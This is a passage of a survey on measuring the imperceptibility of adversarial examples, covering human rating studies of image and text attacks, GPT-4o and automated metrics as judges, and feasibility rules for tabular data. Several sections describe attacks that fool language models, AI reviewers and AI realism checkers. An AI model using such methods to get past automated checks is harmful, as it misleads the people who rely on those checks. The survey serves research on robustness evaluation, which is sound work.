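In a large study, equivalence at the usual 5% level requires t_L to be above 1.645 and t_U to be below −1.645. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

With a margin of 0.2, an observed gap of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.05, t_L is 0.28/0.05 = 5.6 and t_U is −0.12/0.05 = −2.4. Both tests pass, so the study establishes equivalence. If the standard error is 0.10, t_L is 2.8 but t_U is only −1.2, so the second test fails. The table also includes a more precise study with the same observed gap.

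| Standard error | p-value of the ordinary test | 90% confidence interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.031 to 0.129 | A real difference, but within the margin |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.002 to 0.162 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | −0.084 to 0.244 | Undetermined |

The ordinary test finds no significant difference in the last two rows. Its p-value is highest for the noisiest study, which gives the weakest evidence that the images are alike. In the first row, people can detect a difference on average, but it is smaller than the researchers had decided would matter.

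The sample size needed for an equivalence test depends on how much the gap varies from person to person. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a true mean of zero, the formula Lakens gives implies that 54 participants are enough for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.2 points. If the true mean is 0.08 points, the study needs about 107.

### Results for six attacks

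Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, with 346 participants in total. (SemAdv, one of the colour attacks, is a 2018 method by Hosseini and Poovendran, unrelated to the face-editing attack SemanticAdv.) They ran each attack against the same image classifier on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and participants rated only the images that fooled it.

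| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

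No attack came close to the margin of 0.2, although earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible. In all six studies, the test of whether the gap was below 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. A failed equivalence test doesn't normally show that the gap is larger than the margin, but p-values this close to 1 are strong evidence that it is.

NCF (Natural Color Fool) had by far the highest success rate and the worst rating. It recolours whole regions of a picture, often in vivid and unrealistic shades. AdvPP, which mostly sharpens edges and distorts backgrounds, had the best rating but fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. But the more successful attacks were not always more visible. ACA succeeded three times as often as SemAdv and had a slightly smaller gap.

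Each study needs its own baseline because ratings of real photographs vary between studies. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the studies, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images and 0.72 alongside ACA's. Participants in those two studies also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. When altered images are harder to spot, people seem to examine everything more closely and become more suspicious of real photographs. SemAdv's altered images were rated higher than ACA's, but ACA's were rated closer to the real photographs in the same study.

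AdvPP's lead may partly come from the selection problem described in the previous section, since its ratings cover only the 241 images on which it succeeded. The ratings also don't measure label preservation, because nobody asked participants what the pictures contained. This is a serious gap for ACA, which often produces a picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

Fazlija and colleagues later ran a seventh study on GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that creates its images using other models and makes the smallest change expected to work. The attack had about the same rating as AdvPP (−0.52) and a gap of 1.01, but only 108 of the 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the classifier.

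### How much depends on the study design

The participants knew what to look for. The study's public title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", half of the images were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Fazlija and colleagues wrote their instructions to avoid priming, but these conditions would make almost anyone more suspicious than usual. That suspicion is reasonable for testing a claim that people *cannot* see a change. But as in the earlier study with bird photographs, the results probably overstate what people would notice in everyday life.

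It also sets a stricter standard than plausibility. Under the instructions, participants had to rate images with unusual colours, even greyscale ones, as modified, though most people accept a black-and-white photograph as genuine. A study of plausibility needs a different question. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked 121 people, "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" This avoids suggesting that someone has tampered with the picture.

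The choice of victim model may have made the attacks look worse. Fazlija and colleagues used a version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that had been trained to resist small perturbations. Attacks may need more drastic changes to fool it than to fool an ordinary classifier. The colour changes look stronger than those in the attacks' original papers, although those papers may have shown only their best images. DiffAttack's images also did better in the eight-person study, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the victim model.

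To check whether the choice of model mattered, Fazlija and colleagues tested the same images on four ordinary classifiers. They found almost no relation between how real an image looked and how many of the classifiers it fooled, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. They take this as evidence that their findings aren't specific to one model. But all these images had been made to fool the robust model, so the check doesn't show how visible the changes would be in images made to fool a weaker one.

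The participants had a median age of 29 and were disproportionately South African. They used their own screens, which vary in size and quality. Ratings differed somewhat by age, but no age group rated the altered images close to the real ones. The gaps were more than a point, so a more representative sample would be unlikely to reverse the result.

The margin of 0.2 is harder to justify. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three studies and calculated each group's average rating for real photographs. The widest range, for SemAdv, was 0.75 to 1.11, roughly 0.2 on either side of the overall average. This range measures how much ratings vary between groups, but not how large a gap would matter to an attacker or a defender. Tomek and colleagues advise choosing the margin based on the context and the consequences of acting on the result, and stating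 the reasons. The choice makes no difference for these six attacks, since even a margin of one full point would have been too small, but it could decide the result for a better attack.

Testing a better attack might also require more than 50 participants. The p-values for the seventh study imply a standard error of about 0.2, so its 90% confidence interval extended about 0.34 points on either side of the observed gap. Even with an observed gap of zero, the study could not have established equivalence within 0.2. Researchers should estimate the standard error in a pilot study before deciding how many people to recruit.

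Some images can look clearly unrealistic even when average ratings are equivalent, so researchers should also publish the spread of ratings or the share of images rated below some threshold.

### Replacing people with GPT-4o or a metric

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack, including payments to people who fail the screening. Fazlija and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts images and text, could replace the participants. They gave it instructions adapted from the participants' and asked it to rate each image separately on the same scale. Rating all 2,966 images from a fully successful attack would cost about $4.90.

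The table compares GPT-4o with two automatic measures. "Flagged" means GPT-4o gave the image a negative rating. Fréchet distance, like FID, scores a whole set of images, and lower is better. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between TOPIQ and people's ratings of individual images.

| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Mean GPT-4o rating | Fréchet distance | TOPIQ's correlation with people |
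|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | 1,865 | 0.10 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | 793 | 0.14 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | 1,329 | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | 696 | 0.27 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | 548 | −0.06 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | 147 | 0.13 |

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and flagged most images from the four attacks that people also found most obvious. But it flagged only 29% of AdvPP's images, even though people's average rating for that attack was negative. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have concluded that most of AdvPP's images looked real.

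GPT-4o failed mostly because its ratings were poorly calibrated. Its average rating for real photographs was 1.81, much higher than people's, so AdvPP's rating of 0.50 is still 1.31 points below that of real photographs. Ranking the attacks by this gap gives AdvPP, ACA and SemAdv as the three least visible, in the same order as for people. GPT-4o was therefore fairly good at ranking attacks by visibility, but poor at judging whether an attack was imperceptible.

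The set-level metrics did worse. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures into one ranking, NCF came first and AdvPP and ACA last, almost the reverse of people's ranking. The number of images may partly explain this, since Fréchet distance tends to come out too high for small sets, and NCF's set had about 2,700 images while AdvPP's had 241. On kernel distance, a related measure that is less sensitive to sample size, AdvPP scored better than NCF (0.049 against 0.067, where lower is better). A fair comparison would use the same number of images from every attack.

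TOPIQ was the most consistent of 15 full-reference metrics, with the highest correlation with human ratings for four of the six attacks, but its correlation rarely exceeded 0.3. Some of this weakness comes from sparse ratings, since most of NCF's rated images had only one or two each, too few for a reliable average. Sparse ratings can't explain the correlation of only 0.10 for AdvPP, because its images had about ten ratings each.

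### Newer vision-language models

GPT-4o is old, and its successors are much better at some related tasks. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, GPT-5.2 was right 93.8% of the time in one part of the test, compared with 58.3% for GPT-4o. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models and people on 70 real photographs and 140 generated counterparts. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat the young adults' average, although the models' confidence was less well matched to their accuracy.

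These results make it likely, but not certain, that a newer model would also do better than GPT-4o on AdvPP's images. An entirely generated portrait may contain different clues from a photograph with a few distorted background objects. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested 36 models on edited versions of famous photographs. Some models could tell the replacement face from the original when they were shown only the faces, but still judged the full edited photograph authentic. When an edit removed a public figure, models still named that person in up to 72.7% of responses.

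Models and people also notice different flaws. In *DistortBench* (2026), people correctly identified over-smoothed images 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. Yet GPT-4o flagged 88.7% of DiffAttack's images, which are typically over-smoothed, so a model may notice that something is wrong without being able to name it. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a model's ratings matched people's well on overall appearance but were too lenient on visual defects such as unreadable text. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed more closely with people when the differences between images were larger. Models are therefore least dependable on the subtle changes that matter in an imperceptibility test.

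Combining several models doesn't remove the need for human ratings. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), three models judged photographs with artificial weather and similar edits, and their judgments agreed only moderately. Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real images but only 43.8% of the edited ones. The study recommends using such scores to rank images, not as absolute measures of quality. Without human ratings, it could not show which model was right.

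Few studies directly compare people and models on adversarial images. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) added artificial haze to an aerial image and asked people and models whether it looked fake. Of the 30 people, 21 said yes, while the models split 19 to 18. This suggests that people are harder to fool, but the test used only one image, and with so few votes the difference could be due to chance.

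A model that screens images for realism can itself be attacked. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled several commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with images built to attack freely available models. An adversarial image might therefore pass an automated realism check by fooling the model, even if it looks unrealistic to people.

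The safest use of a current model is to screen out attacks with obviously altered images before researchers pay for a human study. Researchers should also give the model real photographs and compare its ratings with people's on a sample of images from each attack. SCOOTER's images and more than 34,000 human ratings are public, so testing a newer model on AdvPP's 241 images would be cheap.

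## Judging adversarial text

An image can change by amounts too small to see, but the smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. A few edits are nearly invisible, such as swapping a Latin letter for an identical-looking Cyrillic one, but simple software can detect them. Otherwise, as Morris and colleagues point out, two different pieces of text are never indistinguishable. The nearest equivalent to an invisible change is one that readers can see but have no reason to question. In one of their examples, a model correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as a negative review, but classified it as positive when "film" became "films".

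Text also has no obvious equivalent of a norm for measuring the size of a change. Changing one letter turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good" and reverses the meaning, while replacing several words with close synonyms can preserve it.

### Four constraints and how attacks break them

Morris and colleagues replace a single budget with the four constraints introduced in the first section: semantics (keeping the meaning), grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion (looking unmodified). The synonym-swapping attack TextFooler broke the semantics constraint when it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and grammaticality when it turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". It also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and means roughly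 the same thing but breaks non-suspicion because hardly any reviewer would write it.

A common measure of overlap is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The distance from "film" to "films" is 1, and from "film" to "movie" it is 5. With a limit of 2, replacing "film" with "movie" breaks the overlap constraint although the words mean the same, while replacing "not" with "now" passes even though it changes the meaning.

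Many word swaps change the meaning of a text because a synonym fits only one sense of the word it replaces. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. One swap changed "model" to "paragon". Another changed "implicit" to "explicit", which reverses the technical claim and is easy to overlook.

### Automatic checks

A program can compute overlap exactly, but it can only estimate the other three. For meaning, most attacks use a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, which the cosine similarity measures:

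cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

For the embeddings u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the cosine similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89, and identical texts score 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Attacks also compare single words this way, often with embeddings designed to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that swapping one word affects the score less as the text gets longer, so the same threshold is more lenient for a long review than for a short one. TextFooler compensates by comparing only the 15 words around each swap.

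For grammar, researchers often use LanguageTool, a free checker that combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. For fluency, they use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each word wₜ from the words before it:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)).

If the language model gives each word of a four-word sentence a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Replacing one word with one of probability 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 56, assuming the other probabilities stay the same. Lower perplexity suggests more natural text, but rare names and slang also raise perplexity, and a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original may have a low one. Perplexity also depends on which model computes it, so a value of 100 means little without the original text's perplexity from the same model.

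Like image metrics, these checks lose much of their value when an attack optimises for them. *LBA*, an attack by Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), searches for texts with high sentence similarity, few changed words, few added grammatical errors and low perplexity. The paper's main comparison uses the same four measures. LBA beat rival attacks that also use only the victim model's predicted label, but some of its lead may come from optimising for those measures.

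### Setting thresholds from human ratings

To interpret a cosine similarity of 0.9, we need to know how people judge texts with that score. Morris and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They first showed the workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, whereas TextFooler had required only 0.5.

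They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 texts per threshold from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". At 0.98, the average rating reached 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

The wording of the question affects the ratings. Asking how "similar" two texts are inflates the scores of word-swapping attacks, because people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Averaging the ratings can also hide one rater's objection. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes how to build a benchmark of Tibetan text, suggests keeping an altered text only if every annotator rates its acceptability at 4 or 5.

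### How stricter constraints change the results

Morris and colleagues used these methods to test two attacks whose designers had said the attacks preserved meaning and grammar. Raters gave average meaning scores of 3.28 to texts from TextFooler and 2.70 to texts from GeneticAttack, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate texts. Both averages are well below 4. Agreement was modest, with about five of the ten raters choosing the same option for a typical text.

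LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. For example, phrases with "a" before a plural, such as "a grates", appeared 294 times in 3,115 altered texts and 20 times in the originals. Workers also judged whether single film-review sentences were real or computer-altered. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals as altered. Their accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

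The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which searches as TextFooler does but applies the new thresholds and rejects any change that adds a grammatical error. Both attacks targeted BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The table compares them on three datasets of reviews and two of sentence pairs, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
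|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. People's accuracy at spotting the altered film-review sentences also fell, to 58.8%. LanguageTool found no added grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's texts, but this was guaranteed because the attack had used the same checker to reject texts.

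Removing the word threshold made the most difference, raising TFAdjusted's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. Strict thresholds also reject some good texts, and an attack that can only swap single words soon runs out of alternatives, so the low success rates don't mean that 80% or 90% of the original successes were bad examples. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to synonym swaps that keep meaning and grammar, but they leave open how well it would resist full paraphrases.

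Constraints can also reverse a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's designers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, which could have been due to a better search method or to looser constraints. (GeneticAttack required a word similarity of 0.75.) When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods on Rotten Tomatoes with the same constraints, GeneticAttack's had the higher success rate, 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under TFAdjusted's stricter ones. TextFooler's advantage had come from its constraints. The first gap is too large to be chance, but the second is only 14 texts in 1,000 and could easily be. GeneticAttack's search also needed far more queries per text, about 3,200 instead of 77 under TextFooler's constraints.

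Better examples were not much more useful as training data. Adding TextFooler's 7,382 altered reviews to BERT's training set lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's 825 raised it slightly. Neither set significantly changed how well the model resisted later attacks.

### When the similarity model makes the mistake

An attack that uses a sentence encoder to check meaning involves two models, the encoder and the model under attack, and either can be wrong. Morris gives an example from a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the model correctly finds that "Two men are sitting down" follows from it. An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly finds a contradiction. But the encoder scores the two versions of the second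 sentence as similar enough to pass, so the attack counts as a success.

Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example. The similarity model S scores it at or above the threshold, S(x, x′) ≥ ε, even though x and x′ differ in meaning. This is an error by S, whatever the victim model does. In a first-order adversarial example, x′ keeps the meaning of x, S correctly scores the two as similar, and the victim model makes the error.

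Morris measures how easily a similarity model fails in this way by attacking it. The attack replaces at least three words with their antonyms, using a language model to reject replacements that are unlikely in context. If the similarity score stays above ε, the similarity model has almost certainly made a mistake. A second attack swaps words for synonyms to fool an ordinary classifier while keeping the same model's similarity score above ε. Morris repeats both attacks at many values of ε and plots the synonym attack's success against the antonym attack's. A good similarity model accepts many synonym swaps at values of ε where it still rejects antonym swaps.

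The summary score, ACCS, is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates. In Morris's illustration, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A model that accepts all the antonym swaps at the same threshold scores 0.

Morris tested two similarity models on three datasets with three classifiers each. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, scored between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder scored higher in all nine comparisons, although by only 0.001 in one. This was surprising because BERTScore had done better than sentence encoders at evaluating machine translation. Good performance on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a similarity model can screen adversarial examples.

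At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, which Morris takes as a sign that most adversarial texts are real errors by the victim model. That inference is weak because the test assumes that synonym swaps preserve meaning, and nobody rated the resulting texts. The antonym attack also measures how often deliberate attempts to fool the similarity model succeed, rather than how often ordinary attacks fool it by accident.

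### What readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these human studies, testing nine word-swapping attacks on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They recruited 378 people, 200 through Prolific and the rest through university networks and social media. Each participant first judged five altered and five original texts one at a time, without seeing two versions of the same text. The texts were at most 50 words long.

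Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts, and conclude that people would put the other 28.1% in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

Even this excess is not the share of texts that changed sentiment, because with only two labels, a person who can't tell what a text means still picks the original label half the time. If the attacks made every affected text so unclear that people had to guess, they affected 0.169 / (0.888 − 0.5) = 44% of the texts. If they clearly reversed the sentiment of every affected text, and people misread these texts as often as the originals, the share is 0.169 / (0.888 − 0.112) = 22%.

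Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered, a difference of 39 percentage points. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between attacks.

| Attack | Correct label | Points below originals | Flagged as altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IGA | 87.5% | 1.3 | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.0 | 63.9% | 2.09 |
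| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.9 | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 4.6 | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 14.0 | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 17.7 | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 25.3 | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 33.4 | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 33.4 | 55.9% | 1.70 |

People's labels for texts altered by BAE and CLARE matched the original labels little more often than chance, but people flagged these texts less often than those from most other attacks. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits into a film review as easily as "wonderful". A fluency check would favour these attacks even though they often change the correct label.

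TextFooler's texts looked odd and lost some of their meaning, but people could still tell whether a review was positive. Clumsy wording barely affects a review's sentiment, but it can change the correct answer when the task is to judge the writing. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024), the model scored the quality of written responses. After TextFooler altered good responses, people judged 65% of them to be bad.

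The study's design partly explains FGA's low flag rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread the texts evenly over different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, but FGA and IGA never change more than 20%. People were more suspicious of texts with more changes, so FGA and IGA had an advantage. The even spread also means the percentages don't describe what each attack typically produces.

Participants were much more likely to flag altered texts that they found unclear. They flagged 86.8% of the least clear altered texts but only 25.5% of the clearest, which was close to the rate for originals. They identified 45% of the altered words in the texts they flagged. In a separate task, where they were told how many words had changed, they found 52%.

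### A puzzling result about grammar

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammatical errors did not make people more suspicious. Participants flagged 44.6% of the altered texts recorded as having errors and 73.0% of those recorded as having none. This would be odd, and a coding mistake is the most likely explanation. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant the text had no errors, but Dyrmishi and colleagues appear to have counted "yes" as an error.

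Other figures support this reading. When participants later compared altered texts with their originals, they said that CLARE added errors least often (16.4%) and BERTAttack most often (55.4%). In the earlier question, CLARE appeared to have the most errors and BERTAttack the fewest. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is −0.91, though it should be positive. If the answers are reversed, bad grammar makes readers suspicious, as expected.

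The comparison with LanguageTool uses the later question, so this problem doesn't affect it. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people said the attacks had added errors to 40.6%. A grammar checker can therefore catch many obvious mistakes, but readers may still find errors in text that it passes.

### Filtering a benchmark by hand

Human checks can also remove bad examples before anyone uses them to test a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this for AdvGLUE, a benchmark that combines 14 kinds of adversarial text for five language tasks. Workers qualified by getting at least 85% of 20 practice questions right. Five of them then labelled each altered text, and the benchmark kept a text only if at least four chose the original text's label.

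The filtering removed about 90% of the texts. TextFooler's success rate on one set of film reviews dropped from 95.4% to 9.0%, and every attack's rate was below 11% on every task. TextBugger, which introduces typos, generally did best, probably because people easily understand misspelled words.

Automatic filters removed most of the 90% of texts that AdvGLUE discarded, although its summary attributes the 90% to changes in meaning and to texts that misled the annotators, and the Tibetan benchmark repeats this. The filters removed 60% to 80% of all the texts, either because they fooled only one of three models or because more than 15% of their words had been changed. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. If the filters removed 70 texts out of 100, people would reject about 18 of the remaining 30. A text that fools only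 one model may be good evidence against that model, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for adversarial text.

Requiring a text to fool several models may even make the human check more necessary, since some questions are hard because they are ambiguous. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that people agree less about the correct answers when stronger models select the hard questions for a test.

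About a third of AdvGLUE's test set did not go through the filter. This part consists of examples written by people, mostly from earlier datasets, and 1,013 texts with added distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". Wang and colleagues considered these examples valid by definition or because of earlier annotation. There appears to be no published audit of AdvGLUE's labels since 2021, so the quality of this part is less certain.

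### Language models as judges of text quality

Recent attack papers often replace sentence encoders, and some of the human raters, with a large language model. The model may judge the text's label, whether two versions mean the same thing, or how natural the writing seems. These tasks differ from deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and models are better at some of them than others. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of ways to control generated text, compared a model's judgments with people's on 100 texts. The model agreed with people 99% of the time on sentiment, 97% on topic, and 73% on fluency. For texts with a middling fluency score, agreement fell to 55%.

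Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge label preservation. They had it classify each altered text and counted how often its answer matched the original label. To measure readability, they also asked it whether it "fully understood" the text. The table gives the results for their own attack.

| Dataset | Correct label, originals | Correct label, altered | "Fully understood", altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
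| Rotten Tomatoes | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG (news) | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

The label scores on the original texts show how much the attack changed the results. It lowered the score by only 1.4 points on IMDB, but by 25 on Rotten Tomatoes, where the texts average about 20 words. The readability scores have no such baseline. GPT-4o answered "fully understood" for only 15.5% of the altered news items, which may be because the attack garbled them or because GPT-4o rarely gives that answer for short news items.

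A wrong label from GPT-4o may also mean either that the attack changed the text's correct label or that it fooled GPT-4o along with the original victim. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o was the victim model, and the attack often succeeded. Ten volunteers therefore labelled 50 altered texts per attack from each of two datasets. They gave the correct label to 70.4% of the new attack's texts from Rotten Tomatoes and 90.6% from IMDB, close to GPT-4o's results. But these texts came from a version of the attack with a larger query budget, and the volunteers did not label any original texts. The new attack's lead of about three points over the next best on Rotten Tomatoes is also too small to be reliable with 50 texts.

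*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an attack that never queries its victim. GPT-2 keeps the first half of a text and rewrites the rest. The researchers had ChatGPT choose between texts from this attack and texts from a rival attack. It preferred the new attack's texts 108 times to 58 for naturalness, 112 to 54 for grammar and 95 to 71 for meaning. The difference for meaning could be chance. ChatGPT had to choose one text each time, so none of these results shows that either attack's texts are good enough.

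The human check in the same paper is more informative because it includes the original texts. Four people judged 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. Their accuracy was only slightly lower on the altered texts than on the originals (82% versus 84% on one dataset, 94% versus 97% on the other), so most texts seem to have kept their label. Participants also found the altered texts slightly more natural than the originals, which were often informal and ungrammatical. But they rated meaning preservation at about 3.8 out of 5, below the threshold of 4 that Morris and colleagues use. A text can keep its label even when its meaning changes; for example, a spam message can still be spam after its second half is completely rewritten.

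### Checking whether two texts mean the same

Other attacks use a judge to decide which texts count as successes. *SECA* (2025), which rewrites questions to make language models give false answers, uses GPT-4.1-Mini to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether two versions are equivalent. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, apply a similar test to systems that answer questions from supplied documents. Their judge checks that each version follows from the other, because a one-way check could miss lost information. For example, "Profits rose" follows from "Profits rose by 5%" but leaves out the figure.

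Even with this test, their strongest rewriting attack succeeded on 47% to 70% of questions for five commercial models on the hardest dataset. Models that resist single-word swaps may therefore be much less robust to full rewording, although the tasks differ too much to compare these results directly with TFAdjusted's.

How far to trust these rates depends on the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Two people checked 150 examples using the same instructions, and Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

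κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters agree on 85% of texts and would agree on 58% by chance, κ is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.64. When the judge and two people rated whether the meaning had survived, κ was 0.680 between the judge and one person, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using the judge, but also shows that whether two texts mean the same thing is partly a matter of opinion.

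Kappa does not give the judge's precision, which researchers would need to correct the success rate. The judge, Gemini, was also one of the victim models. Its agreement with people was about equal on outputs from Gemini and from a rival model, so there was no sign of bias toward its own answers. But a rewording that causes Gemini to fail as a victim might also cause it to err as a judge.

An equivalence judge doesn't test whether the text looks genuine. One of the attacks leaves the question unchanged and adds up to three unrelated tokens (words or word fragments) at the end. Sharma and colleagues treat the result as equivalent because the tokens add no content, and this attack had the highest success rate against most of the models they ran themselves. The altered questions also usually had low perplexity, but perplexity averages over the whole question, so a few odd words at the end of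 a long question have little effect on it, even though a person might notice them at once.

*TextCloak* (2026) alters text so that nobody can usefully train a language model on it without permission. Three people and three recent models gave samples separate scores for stealthiness, fluency and usefulness to a reader. Such a study should report the people's scores apart from the models' scores, since an average over both can hide a disagreement. For attacks, the judge should also be a different model from the one being attacked.

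## Judging tabular records, programs and movement data

Tabular data consists of records with fixed fields, called features, such as a person's income or the length of a web address. Many features have to obey rules, and even a tiny change can break a rule. For example, a bank's software can reject a loan application because two of its numbers don't match.

Suppose someone borrows 12,000 at zero interest and repays 500 a month for 24 months. An attack that lowers only the monthly payment, to 480, changes one number by 4%, but the record now describes an impossible loan because 24 payments of 480 add up to 11,520. If the attack also changes the term to 25 months, the record becomes possible again, because 25 × 480 = 12,000, even though it now differs from the original in two features instead of one. An Lp norm can't detect that the first loan is impossible because it measures only the size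 of the changes.

With interest, the rule is more complicated. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the monthly payment I for a loan of L over T months at a monthly interest rate R:

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

At 1% a month, the payment on the same loan is 564.88. An attack that changes the amount, rate or term has to change the payment to match.

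### Checking a record

A record is feasible if it obeys the rules of its domain. The easiest rules to check concern ranges and types. An age, for example, must be a whole number between 0 and perhaps 120. A category such as employment status often takes up several columns, one for each option, and exactly one must contain a 1 and the rest 0. A program can check these rules without seeing the original record.

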